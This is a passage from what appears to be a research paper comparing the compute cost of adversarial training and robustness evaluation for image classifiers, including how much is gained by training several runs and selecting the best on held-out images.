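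Even a 15-hour evaluation is a modest addition to a 93-hour training run, but for single-step methods on small networks, evaluation can take more compute than training. Square Attack alone may query the network 5,000 times per image in its standard settings. If 4,800 test images survive, that makes 24 million forward passes. A 100-epoch run of N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 takes about 25 million units in the rough count above, and AutoAttack's other three attacks add to the evaluation total. Training ten such networks and testing each of them fully therefore takes substantial compute, even though each network takes little to train.

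Testing a saved checkpoint with twenty-step PGD on the 10,000 test images takes about 30% as much compute as one TRADES epoch. Doing this for the roughly 37 checkpoints in the Taylor experiments adds about 6% to the compute for a 200-epoch run. Running AutoAttack on all 37 could take more compute than the training.

### Spending a fixed budget

Someone who wants one robust network can spend extra compute on a slower method or on several runs of a faster one. With perfect selection, the best of seven runs is on average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, which is 0.2 points if the standard deviation is 0.15 and 0.5 points if it is 0.4. The Taylor method raised the mean by 1.2 points on the WideResNet for 42% more time, so it is a better use of compute than running TRADES with more seeds.

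AWP seems to be a better use of compute than either. It raised the score of TRADES by 3.2 points in the Taylor paper's own results. Its overhead should be between the 13% that Wu and colleagues measured for PGD training and the 22% estimated from the unit count for TRADES, whose loss needs gradients for both clean and attacked images. A run would take 105 to 113 hours, compared with 131 for the Taylor method.

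The best of several runs of a method that uses little compute can't always match one run of a method that uses more. On CIFAR-10, one run of PGD training with averaging takes as much compute as 3.6 runs of N-FGSM. The best of three N-FGSM runs would be expected to score about 48.1% under AutoAttack, more than two points below the average PGD run. The best of two NuAT runs would be expected to come closer, at about 50.2% compared with 50.5% for the average PGD run. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET matches PGD training with averaging using 40% of the compute, so it is the better choice even without selecting among runs, and the compute saved is enough to train a second seed.

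Repeated runs are more useful when some of them collapse, because rejecting a collapsed run can gain forty points, compared with a few tenths of a point from choosing among sound runs.

The choice requires held-out images, and a small set of them can't separate runs that are nearly equal. Let $\sigma$ be the true spread between runs, $\tau$ the measurement noise of each run's score, and $e_n$ the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. The chosen run is then better than average by

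$$e_n\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}} .$$

Suppose two runs disagree on 10% of images, with one surviving the attack and the other not. With 1,000 held-out images, $\tau$ is about 0.7 points. Choosing the best of five runs ($e_5=1.16$) then gives a real gain of 0.23 points if $\sigma=0.4$ but only 0.04 if $\sigma=0.15$. Holding out 10,000 images would raise the gain at $\sigma=0.4$ to 0.41 points, but it would remove a fifth of CIFAR-10's training images, which would probably lower accuracy by more than the selection raises it.

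In the example with $\sigma=0.4$, the chosen run appears to be 0.94 points above average on the held-out images, but it is really 0.23 points above. A fresh test set removes this bias, as long as nobody uses it to make further choices.

The attack used to choose a run matters as much as the images, because PGD can make a run with masked gradients look more robust than all the runs without them. Running AutoAttack on 1,000 held-out images takes 0.7 to 1.5 hours for the WideResNets in Croce and colleagues' table, about a tenth of the time of a full evaluation. For five TRADES runs, this would add less than 2% to the training time, though the hardware may differ somewhat.

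A lighter attack can do some of the screening. To compare robustness between classes, Croce and colleagues ran one of AutoAttack's PGD variants for only 20 steps against each of three wrong classes, and the results differed from the full evaluation by less than 0.5 points on average. This is accurate enough to identify a collapsed run but not to rank the others. The lighter attack also relies on gradients, so the runs that pass the screening still need to be tested with Square Attack.

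If a method is to train five networks and keep the best, researchers have to repeat the whole procedure to measure how much its results vary. Three repetitions take 15 training runs. A baseline selected the same way takes another 15, which doubles the total compute if a single run takes the same amount for both.
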